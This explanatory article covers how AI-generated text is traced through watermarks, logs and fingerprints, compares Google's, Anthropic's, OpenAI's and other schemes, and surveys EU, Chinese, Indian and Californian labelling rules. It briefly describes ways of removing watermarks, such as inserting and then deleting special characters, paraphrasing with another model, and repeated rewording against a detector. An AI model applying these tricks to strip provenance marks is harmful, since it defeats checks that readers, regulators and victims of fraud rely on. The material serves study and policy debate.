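# Tracing AI-generated text to the models and people behind it

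## How generated text can be traced

Tracing AI-generated text may mean identifying the language model that wrote it, the exchange in which a user requested it, or the user's account. Language models are the software behind services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of the tracing techniques are recent. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, dates the research largely to 2023. According to the study, completed in January 2026, none of the major providers offered an easy tool for checking whether its models had written a given text. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that serve the European market to mark what their models generate in a form that machines can detect. Around 190 signatories have joined a code of practice on how to do so, according to *How Claude's text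 watermark works* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude.

Suppose a comment of about 250 words under a local news story falsely accuses a named restaurant owner of serving spoiled meat. It reads like machine writing, and the owner asks which model wrote it, in which conversation, and for whom.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If the owner learns that Claude wrote the paragraph, any Claude user could still be the person behind it. The conversation, meaning the prompts and replies in which the paragraph first appeared, would show what the user typed, which matters because the user might have asked for a damaging lie or only for better grammar in a rumour received from elsewhere. The account is the login or paying customer under which the conversation took place, and it may not correspond to one person. A company that builds an app on somebody else's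 model may use a single account for all of the app's customers, in which case a trace to the account stops at the company.

The person who posted the paragraph may have received it by email or bought it from a marketing agency, without ever having used a model. That person would then be a fourth party, separate from the model's developer, the account holder and the person at the keyboard. The wording doesn't reveal who submitted the comment, although the news site's records might. Tracing text to a model is also imprecise. Anthropic concedes that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude also carries the watermark, whoever wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word of the translation.

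### How a model writes

A model composes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Three English words usually come to about four tokens, so the restaurant paragraph is about 330 tokens long. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given everything written so far. In a step called *sampling*, the software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Sugary" is very unlikely to come next, while "overcast" and "grey" are both quite likely. The choice between those two depends on a random number, and the reader will hardly care which one appears.

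*Entropy* measures how much real choice there is at such a point. Its unit is the bit, and the formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of a candidate token and the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose only "overcast" and "grey" are possible. If each has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the same as one toss of a fair coin. If "overcast" has a probability of 0.9 and "grey" 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. After "2 + 2 =", "4" has nearly all the probability, so the entropy is close to zero.

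*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they again add up to 1. For the uneven pair of words above, this gives:

| Temperature | "overcast" | "grey" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.10 bits |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.47 bits |
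| 2 | 75% | 25% | 0.81 bits |

As the temperature approaches zero, the likelier word wins every time and no choice remains.

Entropy adds up over a passage. If 330 tokens carried an average of half a bit each, a figure chosen only for illustration, the paragraph would hold 165 bits, and two conversations would be very unlikely to produce the same paragraph by chance. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's word choices, also depend on entropy. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported on the test results OpenAI published for its own watermark in October 2026. OpenAI's software found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. The rates were substantially lower for content with less flexible wording, such as mathematics. Temperature can also affect a watermark. According to Anthropic's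 *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark may not be reliably present in text from several older Claude models when a customer changes the temperature from its default.

### Three kinds of trace

A provider can deliberately mark its output. For files such as images, the mark may be a content credential, a signed note in the file's metadata that follows an open industry standard called C2PA. Text copied out of a chat window can't carry metadata, so the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) accepts a watermark alone for such text, and asks for one in passages longer than 200 tokens. Anthropic's watermark uses a secret *key* and the preceding few words to make the choices that a random number generator would otherwise make. A *detector* is a program that uses the key to test how well a text fits the resulting pattern. The pattern is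 in the words themselves, so it survives copying and pasting. Only the key holder and those it gives access to can check for the pattern. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, law enforcement, the media and independent researchers, and to some enterprises that must check their own output. OpenAI grants access to researchers and expert organisations case by case. The Code permits such limits for free-form text because watermarks in it may be less reliable.

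Whether the restaurant paragraph carries a watermark depends on where it came from. Anthropic watermarks the output of its supported models worldwide. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT text only for eligible users in the EU. For business customers who reach its models through other software, it does so only if they ask. A paragraph from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, may well have no watermark, because whoever runs the model can delete the watermarking step from the code. Researchers have tried to prevent this by building the pattern into the parameters. Such watermarks are harder to remove, but Puccetti finds that they tend to be less effective and need longer texts for reliable detection.

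Providers can also store everything their models generate, along with details such as the time and the user's identity, which Puccetti calls logging. To test a paragraph found elsewhere, the provider searches the store for similar text and counts anything above a set threshold of similarity as a match. A match can answer all of the restaurant owner's questions, since the stored entry may show the model, the conversation and the account. The record stays with the provider and is not carried in the text, so only the provider can run the search, or someone to whom it gives access, willingly or under legal compulsion. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) uses a complete record of this kind, which it calls a ledger, as the standard for judging other methods, because the full history of prompts and responses can be used to check whether a particular string belongs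 to that provider.

Real records fall short of the ideal ledger, partly by design. Puccetti points out that permanently storing every output would conflict with the right to erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and considers this problem harder to solve than the technical ones. The Code makes logging optional. According to the law firm Freshfields, its first draft required logging "where necessary". A provider may also store a condensed descriptor of each text, similar to a hash, instead of the text itself. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code calls this "fingerprinting", which can be confusing because computer scientists also use the word for something that involves no stored copy.

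The other sense is the *statistical fingerprint*, a set of unintended regularities that distinguish one model's prose from another's. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates fingerprints from watermarks by intention. Someone embeds a watermark deliberately and later checks for it with a key, whereas a fingerprint arises by itself and an examiner finds it by comparing the text with known samples. An attentive reader can notice some of these regularities, such as AI models' fondness for the word "quietly", which Anthropic mentions. Commercial detection services such as Pangram, which have no access to Anthropic's key, look for similar patterns. A fingerprint stays with the text wherever it goes, as a watermark does, but anyone who can collect enough output from the candidate models can attempt a comparison without the developers'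 permission. Because all of a model's users get text with the same habits, a fingerprint can help with the restaurant owner's question about the model but hardly at all with the questions about the conversation and the account. The habits also shift with the prompt and the sampling settings, so Liu and colleagues would treat a match as probabilistic evidence, not cryptographic proof.

### What a mark can hold, and how tests go wrong

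Most current watermarks are *zero-bit*, according to *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* (2026). They carry no message, so the detector reports only whether the mark is present. A *multi-bit* watermark also carries a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages, so 20 bits are enough to number about a million accounts and 30 bits about a billion. Puccetti describes work by Li and colleagues that aims to attribute a text to the user who requested it by combining a multi-bit watermark with the provider's logs.

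A watermark with an empty message can still reveal who the user is. If a provider gave every account its own key, each mark would still be zero-bit, but the provider could try the keys one by one, and the key that matched would identify the account. The link between a key and the account or group that holds it is the *key binding*, and what a watermark reveals depends on it as much as on the message. Anthropic addresses both, stating that neither the watermark nor its key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat.

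Tests for a watermark, a stored copy or a fingerprint all make mistakes. The *false positive rate* is the share of texts without a given mark or source that the test wrongly reports as having it. If a university runs 10,000 human-written essays through a detector with a false positive rate of 1%, it should expect about 100 false alarms. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a detector that flagged every text would catch all the marked ones. OpenAI's detection rates of 80% and 95% are for a target false positive rate of 1%. Puccetti reports that 1% is the usual rate in research, but that a provider with heavy traffic may want fewer than one false alarm in a million human texts.

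*Attribution* means naming a text's source, which may be a model, a conversation or an account, and how informative an attribution is depends on which source it names. Attributing text to a model is harder than telling machine prose from human prose, because the test must also rule out every other model. *Linkability* is whether someone can show that two texts come from the same source, whether or not that source is named. Suppose a second false accusation appears a month later, on another site and under another pseudonym, and both paragraphs contain the same hidden account number. An investigator who can read the number but has no access to the provider's customer list still learns that both came from one account. If the author of either paragraph is later identified by ordinary means, the other paragraph loses its anonymity too, so a mark can harm a user's privacy without containing a name.

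People disagree about how far providers should go in making text traceable. Anthropic and OpenAI have built watermarks that point to their models but carry no information about the user, and some people think tracing should stop there. Others want the trace to reach the account, so that the restaurant owner, or a court acting on the owner's behalf, can pursue the account holder. Still others think nobody should rely on marks in text at all. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

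## The case for marking the model and not the person

People who want tracing to stop at the model think readers deserve to know when a machine helped write a text, but that nobody needs to know who used it. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* argues that people should have better context about what they find online, "including whether it was created or edited with AI". Anthropic says its watermark cannot identify a particular person, organisation or chat. According to Rijo, OpenAI's detector reports only whether it has found an OpenAI watermark, and does not identify the user or reveal any prompts. OpenAI's help page *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* likewise warns that the file checker does not show who created the content or why.

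Much of the argument for marking only the model depends on what readers can use. Knowing that a machine wrote a hotel review helps someone decide how far to trust it, but an account number would add little. Many people use models for ordinary reasons, such as translating a letter or fixing their grammar, and a text that doesn't carry their identity can't leak it to an employer or a hostile government. The drawback is that a positive test would tell a restaurant owner that a model wrote a fake review, but not who was responsible.

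### Replacing chance with a key

These watermarks depend on numbers that look random but that the key holder can reproduce. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, in which the French AI company Mistral describes its own watermark, explains the idea with coin tosses. Someone feeds a secret number into a formula that produces a sequence of heads and tails. The sequence looks like ordinary tossing to everyone else, but the person with the secret number can reproduce it and work out how likely a match would be by luck. An ordinary coin would match a given run of 12 tosses about once in 4,096 attempts.

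Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working as a guest researcher at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 to choose a language model's words in this way. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes the procedure. For each candidate for the next token, the software puts the secret key, the last few tokens of the text and the candidate through a *pseudorandom function*, a fixed calculation whose results look random to anyone without the key. The result is a number R between 0 and 1. The software then raises each R to the power 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave that candidate, and picks the candidate with the largest result.

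Take the sentence about the cold weather again, with "overcast" at 90% and "grey" at 10%, and suppose the key produces these numbers:

| Candidate | Probability p | Keyed number R | R to the power 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "overcast" | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| "grey" | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

"Grey" wins, although the model gave it only one-ninth the probability of "overcast". It needed a keyed number close to 1, because raising R to the tenth power greatly shrinks anything lower. With a keyed number of 0.80, its result would have been only 0.11, and "overcast" would have won. With these powers, if the keyed numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, "overcast" wins nine times in ten and "grey" once, just as in ordinary sampling. Sander and colleagues compare the procedure to a race in which each candidate runs a lane of random length at a speed equal to its probability.

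The detector needs the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model. For each token, it recomputes R from the preceding tokens and gives a score of −ln(1 − R), which is high when R is close to 1. "Grey" in the example scores 3.0. In text without the watermark, the words don't depend on the key, and the scores average 1. In marked text, the chosen words tend to have high R values, which raises the average to 1.5 for choices between two equally likely words. A hundred such choices would score about 150 in total, compared with about 100 for unmarked text. Fewer than one unmarked text in 100,000 would reach 150 by chance.

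Few token choices in real prose are that evenly balanced. When only one token fits, as after "2 + 2 =", its probability is close to 1, so it is chosen whatever number the key gives it, and the average score stays at 1.

### An average that stays the same

Researchers call a scheme like Aaronson's *unbiased* or *distortion-free*. Whatever the preceding text, each possible next word has the same probability as it would without the watermark, averaged over all the keys the provider might have chosen. Anthropic can therefore say that its watermark does not make Claude favour "overcast" over "grey" and would never push it towards an odd synonym such as "nubilous".

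A watermark key can change the odds of individual words even when the average over all keys stays the same. Xiang Li, first author of the technical report on OpenAI's watermark, explained this in an interview with China Science Daily (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely. But a provider uses one particular key, which makes one of the words more likely at this point in the sentence. The odds change again at the next point because the preceding words are different, so the watermark doesn't create a general preference for one word.

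In Aaronson's scheme, a fixed key and the preceding words completely determine the next word, so a user who sends the same prompt twice gets the same answer word for word. This is a drawback for anyone who wants several drafts to choose from. 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, compares this to a chef who chooses dishes by a secret code. Averaged over every possible code, the dishes come out in the proportions on the menu, but under any one code, a customer who repeats an order always gets the same dish.

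Repetition within a single text causes a similar problem. Computer code often repeats the same short run of tokens, and each time the run produces the same keyed numbers and therefore the same bias toward certain next tokens. Each token still has the right probability on average, but the answer as a whole does not. According to Sander and colleagues, one remedy is to return to ordinary random sampling whenever a run of tokens repeats, though this weakens the signal somewhat.

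The available tests suggest that users do not notice watermarking. Anthropic cites an experiment in which Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to part of its Gemini chatbot traffic and found no statistically significant change in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Human raters who compared answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. OpenAI reported no meaningful loss on several benchmarks for its Astra model. The companies tested their own products, but these results are expected from a scheme that is unbiased at each word.

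### Green lists, tournaments and entropy budgets

Not every watermark leaves the average alone. In the *green list* method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary into a green part and a red part at each step. The software then raises the probability of every green word before it samples. The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green words. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, a text of T tokens that someone wrote without the key should contain about γT green tokens, and the test statistic measures how far the actual count G exceeds that number:

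z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, the restaurant paragraph of 330 tokens should have about 165 green tokens when unmarked. If the detector counts 205, the z-score is 40 / 9.08, or 4.4, and fewer than one unmarked text in 100,000 would score that high by chance.

The choice between "overcast" and "grey" shows the drawback. Suppose the method multiplies the odds of green words by about 7.4, a typical strength in research. When only "grey" is on the green list, its probability rises from 10% to 45%. When only "overcast" is, the probability of "grey" falls to 1.5%. When both words have the same colour, it stays at 10%. The average over these four equally likely cases is about 17%, so the model uses "grey" more often than it otherwise would. Sander and colleagues describe this as trading quality for detectability. In return, the method leaves some real randomness in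 each choice, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which the company described in *Nature* in 2024, picks each word by a tournament. The software first draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities, with repeats allowed. In the simplest version, it then uses the key and the preceding words to give every word a score of 0 or 1 for each round. Candidates compete in pairs, the one with the higher score advances, and the software breaks ties at random. Suppose the four draws are "overcast", "overcast", "grey" and "overcast". The first pair are both "overcast", so that word advances whatever its score. In the second pair, "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, so "grey" advances. The final uses new scores, and this time "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, so "overcast" wins.

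A detector with the key recomputes the scores that each word in a text would have had. About half of the scores are 1s in unmarked text, and somewhat more are in marked text, because words with 1s tend to win the tournament. The tournament is unbiased because the scores don't depend on which words the model prefers. With a randomly chosen key, each of the four draws is equally likely to win, so a word's chance of winning equals its chance of being drawn. The draws are fresh each time, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Anthropic uses a version of this approach for Claude.

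OpenAI's method, *textGrain*, limits how much the key can influence the text. Fixing the key makes the next word more predictable, so it removes some of the model's entropy at that step. The *entropy budget*, β, is the largest share of that entropy that the watermark may remove on average. At β = 0 the model samples as usual and there is no mark. A higher β gives a stronger mark and less variety between answers to the same prompt.

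The technical report's own example, as 机器之心 relates it, starts from the words "The morning was". The model gives "warm" 30%, "cold" 25%, "mild" 15%, and "calm", "sunny" and "bright" 10% each. The key and the preceding words divide the candidates into blocks, here "warm" with "calm", "cold" with "sunny", and "mild" with "bright". The software then sets up a grid with one row for each block and several columns, all equally likely. The key fills the grid with random costs. A calculation known as *optimal transport* spreads each block's probability over the columns, putting more of it where the cost is low. It may move probability between columns but has to keep each block's total the same, and it has to stay within the budget. The key finally picks one column, which gives the blocks the probabilities for this step:

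| Block | Model's probability | Probability with this key |
|---|---|---|
| "warm", "calm" | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| "cold", "sunny" | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| "mild", "bright" | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The software picks a block at random using the new probabilities, then picks a word from that block in the original proportions. The chance of "cold" rises from 25% to about 49%, and the chance of "warm" falls from 30% to 3%. Other columns offset these changes, so the average across columns stays the same. In this draw the entropy drops from 2.43 bits to about 1.96, a loss of about a fifth. The budget limits only the average loss over keys, so the loss at a single word can be larger or smaller than β allows.

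For detection, textGrain adds up scores much as Aaronson's scheme does. The retained randomness may have drawbacks. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) proved that under some conditions, in long and heavily edited texts where the model had little choice of words, the best possible test would find Aaronson's mark but no test would find textGrain's. They trace the weakness to the limited number of columns in the grid, not to the entropy budget, and they constructed another unbiased scheme that loses the same entropy and remains detectable where textGrain is not. The transport calculation also takes time, which Sander and colleagues, whose employer has a competing watermark, measured at 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in their implementation and 0.2 to 0.4 in a minimal one.

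These calculations use only the key, the preceding tokens and the model's probabilities, so a provider that uses the same key for everyone produces a mark that carries no information about the user. This is the technical basis for Anthropic's statement about its watermark and its key. The same mathematics would work just as well with a separate key for every account, or with a multi-bit message, so users' privacy depends on the provider's decision not to identify them this way. That decision can be hard to check from outside. Mistral's scheme, for instance, picks one of several hidden sets of keys at random for each request to restore variety between answers. A reader without the keys could not tell this harmless arrangement from one that assigned the sets to groups of customers.

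### What EU law requires

Like the companies, the EU's AI Act favors a sign that a machine made the content, not a sign of who was responsible. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. They must do this as far as is technically feasible and the medium allows. Adobe's *The AI watermark paradox* explains that the Act doesn't prescribe an algorithm and leaves room for watermarks, metadata, logging and fingerprints. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, notes that the duty took effect in August, but that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market by then until December 2 to comply.

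A study for the European Commission (2026) assesses marking techniques against five criteria drawn from Article 50. *Effectiveness* is how well a technique tells AI text from human text, and *robustness* includes how well it withstands editing. *Reliability* covers consistent performance across different kinds of writing and resistance to forgery. *Accessibility* is how easily people can check for a mark and understand the result. *Interoperability* would mean a single way of detecting marks from any provider. Current watermarks are furthest from achieving interoperability. Each company has its own keys and method, as 樊 points out, so a reader with a suspicious text would have to try one company's detector after another.

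The Code of Practice that the Commission published in June 2026 turns the duty into more specific measures. Signing is voluntary, but an imperceptible watermark is a basic requirement for companies that sign. Anthropic signed as a provider of both models and finished systems. It tells companies that build products on Claude to work out for themselves what Article 50 requires of them, so they may have obligations beyond the watermark in the model.

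The Act also exempts text that a model has only proofread. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, notes that Claude's watermark covers such text anyway, while a publisher may publish an article written entirely by AI without a visible label. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a communications team that uses Claude to clean up or translate a human-written press release and ends up with an AI signature on it.

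Whether a detector can find Claude's watermark in a person's text depends on how much Claude rewrote. When Claude corrects commas in a page of someone else's prose, it copies nearly every word, and copying leaves almost no entropy for the watermark to use. Anthropic says the corrections may be too few to register. A translation carries the full watermark, so the detector would report Claude's involvement even though every idea came from a person.

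### Why OpenAI held back an earlier watermark

OpenAI had a text watermark long before the law applied. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reported in August 2024, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the system had been ready for about a year and that the company was divided over releasing it. Some ChatGPT users had said they would use the service less if it had watermarks.

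OpenAI's public explanation, in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), focused on other problems. Translating the text or rewriting it with another model weakened the mark. So did asking the model to put a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. This trick works against any scheme that computes its numbers from the preceding tokens, because deleting the characters changes those tokens and the detector can no longer reproduce the numbers. OpenAI also pointed out that even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms across a large volume of text.

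It was also concerned that a watermark could be unfair to non-native speakers of English by stigmatising AI as a writing aid. This objection applies to the new watermarks too, and leaving out the user's identity does not fully answer it. If a teacher had access to a detector, they could connect an anonymous mark in an essay to the student whose name is on it, but they couldn't tell from the mark whether the student had asked for a whole essay or for help with the grammar. The promise that a watermark can't be traced to a user is therefore strongest for texts that circulate without a name.

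### Signed notes in files

In 2024, OpenAI expressed some hope for metadata. Files can carry a *content credential*, a signed note defined by the C2PA standard. For an image from ChatGPT, it can record which app and model made the image and what happened to it afterwards. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user generates a picture of a caterpillar and then adds a Santa hat, and the credential lists the edit and the conversion to another file format. OpenAI signs the credential cryptographically, which makes it very hard for anyone else to alter or fake. OpenAI concludes that such metadata has no false positives, whereas a watermark detector always works with probabilities.

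Credentials, like watermarks, can leave out any information about the user. Anthropic's note says that Claude made or processed the file and includes no identifying information. Leaving that information out is also a choice. Chinese rules on labelling AI content, as 樊 describes them, require file metadata to include the provider's name or code and a content number. A provider that kept suitable records could use that number to look up where the file came from.

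A credential is easy to lose because it is attached to the file and is not part of what people see or read. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* lists uploading, downloading, resizing, changing the format and taking a screenshot among the ways to lose it. Text loses it even more easily, because copying a paragraph from a chat window into a comment box transfers the words, and possibly their formatting, but no signed note about their origin. Even if the news site had received the restaurant paragraph in a file with a valid credential, a reader who copied the paragraph into an email would send it without one. For images, OpenAI adds an invisible SynthID watermark as a second layer, which can survive when the metadata does not. Of these two layers, only a watermark can stay with copied text.

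### Who marks text, and who can check

Google was the first of the large providers to put a text watermark into a widely used product, with SynthID-Text in Gemini. Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026 and OpenAI followed on October 5. In early December the arrangements were as follows:

| Provider | Method | Text covered | Access to the text detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini | Early testers and a waiting list when Google announced its detector portal in May 2025 |
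| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Output of 19 listed Claude models, worldwide | Private preview for eligible organisations and some enterprises |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU; selected models elsewhere if an API customer switches it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic's list runs from Claude Opus 3 to the current Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It includes many models from before August, to which the company has been adding the watermark. The watermark is also present when customers use the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic says it marks text outside the EU, where the Act doesn't require it, because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

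OpenAI limited its watermark rollout in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex to the EU because, according to Rijo, it wanted "room to learn from real-world use and feedback" before going further. It planned to complete that rollout over several weeks, while API customers, businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, could switch the watermark on at once. OpenAI's documents did not name the models that support the watermark or say which ChatGPT users are eligible. Outside the EU, most ChatGPT text therefore probably has no watermark, while recent Claude text usually does.

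Other companies are following. Meta has released a watermark called TextSeal, and Mistral published Keyrings on December 2, the day the EU's transition period ended. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source. Outsiders could then study the method and use it in their own models, but they would also need OpenAI's key to detect OpenAI's marks.

Restricted access to detectors is hard to reconcile with the claim that readers deserve to know. Anyone can check a file with free web tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the restaurant owner's customers cannot check a paragraph. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", because a company can meet its legal duty with a mark that the people who receive the text cannot read. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, quotes Aaronson as "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that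 the public still had no effective detection tools.

The companies have reasons to restrict access to their detectors. OpenAI kept its detector off the public web because it could miss watermarks or produce false positives. Li told China Science Daily that with unlimited access, someone could keep rewording a text and retesting it until the watermark disappeared. These serious problems weaken the case for marking the model today, because readers who can't run the test themselves learn whether a model wrote a text only if a regulator or newspaper decides to check.

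Meta's TextSeal is a possible compromise. It uses two keys. The provider can publish one so that anyone can run a weaker version of the test, and keeps the other secret. The provider uses both keys for full verification, which can also show whether someone has tampered with the public part of the mark.

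## The case for tracing text to an account

Someone who learns that a machine wrote a phishing message can delete it, but the sender can still try the next person. This is why some people want text to be traceable to an account. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) describes a romance scam in which a bot running on ChatGPT talks people into transferring large sums of money. The victims won't check love letters for a watermark. A messaging platform might detect the mark and ban the bot, but the scammer can move to another platform. When the scam comes to light, the police, the platform or OpenAI may have the bot's messages, but a mark that identifies only the model does not help them arrest the scammer or protect future victims.

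If the messages also revealed the account, OpenAI could cut off the scammer's access to the model, which would stop the bot on every platform. Victims or prosecutors could take the account holder to court. The account's stored conversations might include the names of other people the bot was writing to, and someone could warn them before they paid.

Researchers who design multi-bit watermarks make the same case, usually briefly. Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text*, want to embed a user's ID so that investigators can trace phishing emails and fake news. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveMark*, also propose messages that identify the user. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, write that practical applications increasingly need marks that hold details such as user IDs and timestamps.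 *QuantileMark* (2026) names accountability as the main ethical goal of such marks, and *HiMark* (2026) adds copyright protection. The results reported for these schemes measure how accurately a detector recovers the hidden message. Tracing depends on that accuracy, but the results don't show whether fraud falls when scammers know about the marks, so the claim that tracing would reduce abuse rests on reasoning so far.

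Cohen and colleagues also consider people who pool their accounts. Three users might each ask ChatGPT for part of a shoddy legal brief, then combine the parts and edit the result. A good scheme should identify at least one of the three and never an innocent user. No scheme can guarantee finding all three, because the group could submit text that came entirely from one member's account.

### Four reasons to want the account

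"Accountability" covers several aims, and a trace must do different things to serve each. One aim is deterrence. The method that Cohen and colleagues use against pooled accounts comes from tracing pirated films, where a distributor puts a different code in each reviewer's copy. A reviewer who knows about the code has a reason not to leak the film. Similarly, a mark in generated text can deter only users who know about it and expect somebody to check.

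Tracing should also deter people who misuse a model often more than those who do so occasionally. To take an invented rate, suppose one scam message in 1,000 reaches someone who has it checked. A scammer who sends 5,000 messages from one account then has less than a 1% chance of escaping every check (0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.007), while someone who sends a single message has a 99.9% chance of escaping.

Investigators need more than an account number to identify a person. They can use the number to find the provider's customer records, but those records identify the person only if they contain accurate information, such as a working phone number or a payment card in the right name. A provider that only wants to enforce its terms of use does not need the name, because it can close an account by number.

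*QuantileMark* relies on this separation to protect privacy, since only the provider can read the mark and connect it to a user. The paper also argues that the mark is harmless as long as the user keeps the text private. It concedes that providers could track people and would need strong privacy policies to prevent profiling. The design therefore protects users from strangers, but much less from the provider or from a government that can compel the provider to identify them.

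Some people want to trace users only to debug complicated software. *WaterLLMarks*, by Lavaur and François, deals with applications that split one request among several companies' services, so that no single company can follow it from start to finish. Before a prompt leaves the user's application, their tool adds a tag computed from the prompt and a secret key that the user shares with the service providers. The tool can put the tag in brackets at the front of the prompt, or hide it by swapping letters for lookalikes and using spaces of different widths. Each provider removes the tag and tries the keys it holds until one fits. In a demonstration, a provider used the result to decide which documents a user was allowed to retrieve.

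Lavaur and François tested the tool on 520 questions about scientific papers. The hidden tag did not fit into 358 of them because they were too short, so the tool had to use a model to write longer versions. The bracketed tag changed the answers less. Compared with answers to untagged prompts, answers averaged 0.90 with the bracketed tag and 0.82 with the hidden one, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Anyone can delete a tag in brackets. That hardly matters when the user wants the system to work, but a scammer would delete it immediately. The tag also marks the request, so it would not help anyone who finds the finished text elsewhere.

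### Identifier rules in China, India and California

Three jurisdictions already require identifiers in some AI-generated content, although none of them requires the user's name.

China's rules come closest to account tracing. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, cover text as well as images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Generated text usually needs a visible notice as well as the file metadata that 樊 described. The content number in that metadata identifies an item, but a reader can't use it to find out who requested the item. Pasted text doesn't include the number. The Measures also encourage providers to use watermarks but don't require them to.

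The log duty applies when a user asks for content without the visible notice and the provider supplies it. The provider may do so only after making clear in the user agreement that the user is responsible for labelling the content. It must then keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the content. Separate Chinese rules on "deep synthesis" services, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify their users' real identities, for instance through a phone number or identity document. A provider could therefore trace a content number to a log entry and then to a real name, if its logs connect the number with the account.

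India's rules, which took effect on February 20, 2026, define "synthetically generated information" as audio, visual or audio-visual material that looks or sounds real, according to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2026) reports that the ministry's FAQ says the rules don't cover pure text, although misleading captions on a fake video can be part of an unlawful item. A minister described the problem more broadly in a statement to parliament in August, listing synthetic text among the threats from deepfakes, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

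Indian platforms must, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or a similar marker, including a unique identifier. The identifier points to the intermediary's "computer resource", meaning the platform's system used to make or change the content. WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) objects that the identifier shows which platform was used but not what the AI did. If a human rights group used AI to subtitle its footage, the video would permanently carry the platform's identifier, with no note that only the subtitles were AI-generated. WITNESS, itself a human rights organisation, adds that nothing in the rules prevents a government from making platforms match identifiers to user accounts.

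Another part of the Indian rules may require a platform to suspend the account of a user who breaks the rules on synthetic content, preserve the account's logs and disclose the user's identity to the complainant or to an authority. Vikaspedia's summary says that disclosure happens where the law requires it and in accordance with due process. WITNESS disputes that the rules provide due process, because users get no advance notice and no way to contest the identification. It wants disclosure to go through a court or the police, since a false complaint could otherwise unmask a journalist. These objections are to a weak procedure, so a supporter of account tracing could accept them and ask for a court order in every case.

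The California AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026, and the state rewrote much of it on September 30. The current version, which CalMatters (2026) publishes, includes text as a possible output of a generative AI system but requires marking only for images, video and audio. As far as is technically feasible, providers must put a hidden disclosure in such content with the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The law does not define the unique identifier. Since the provider and system version have their own entries, the identifier probably refers to the individual item.

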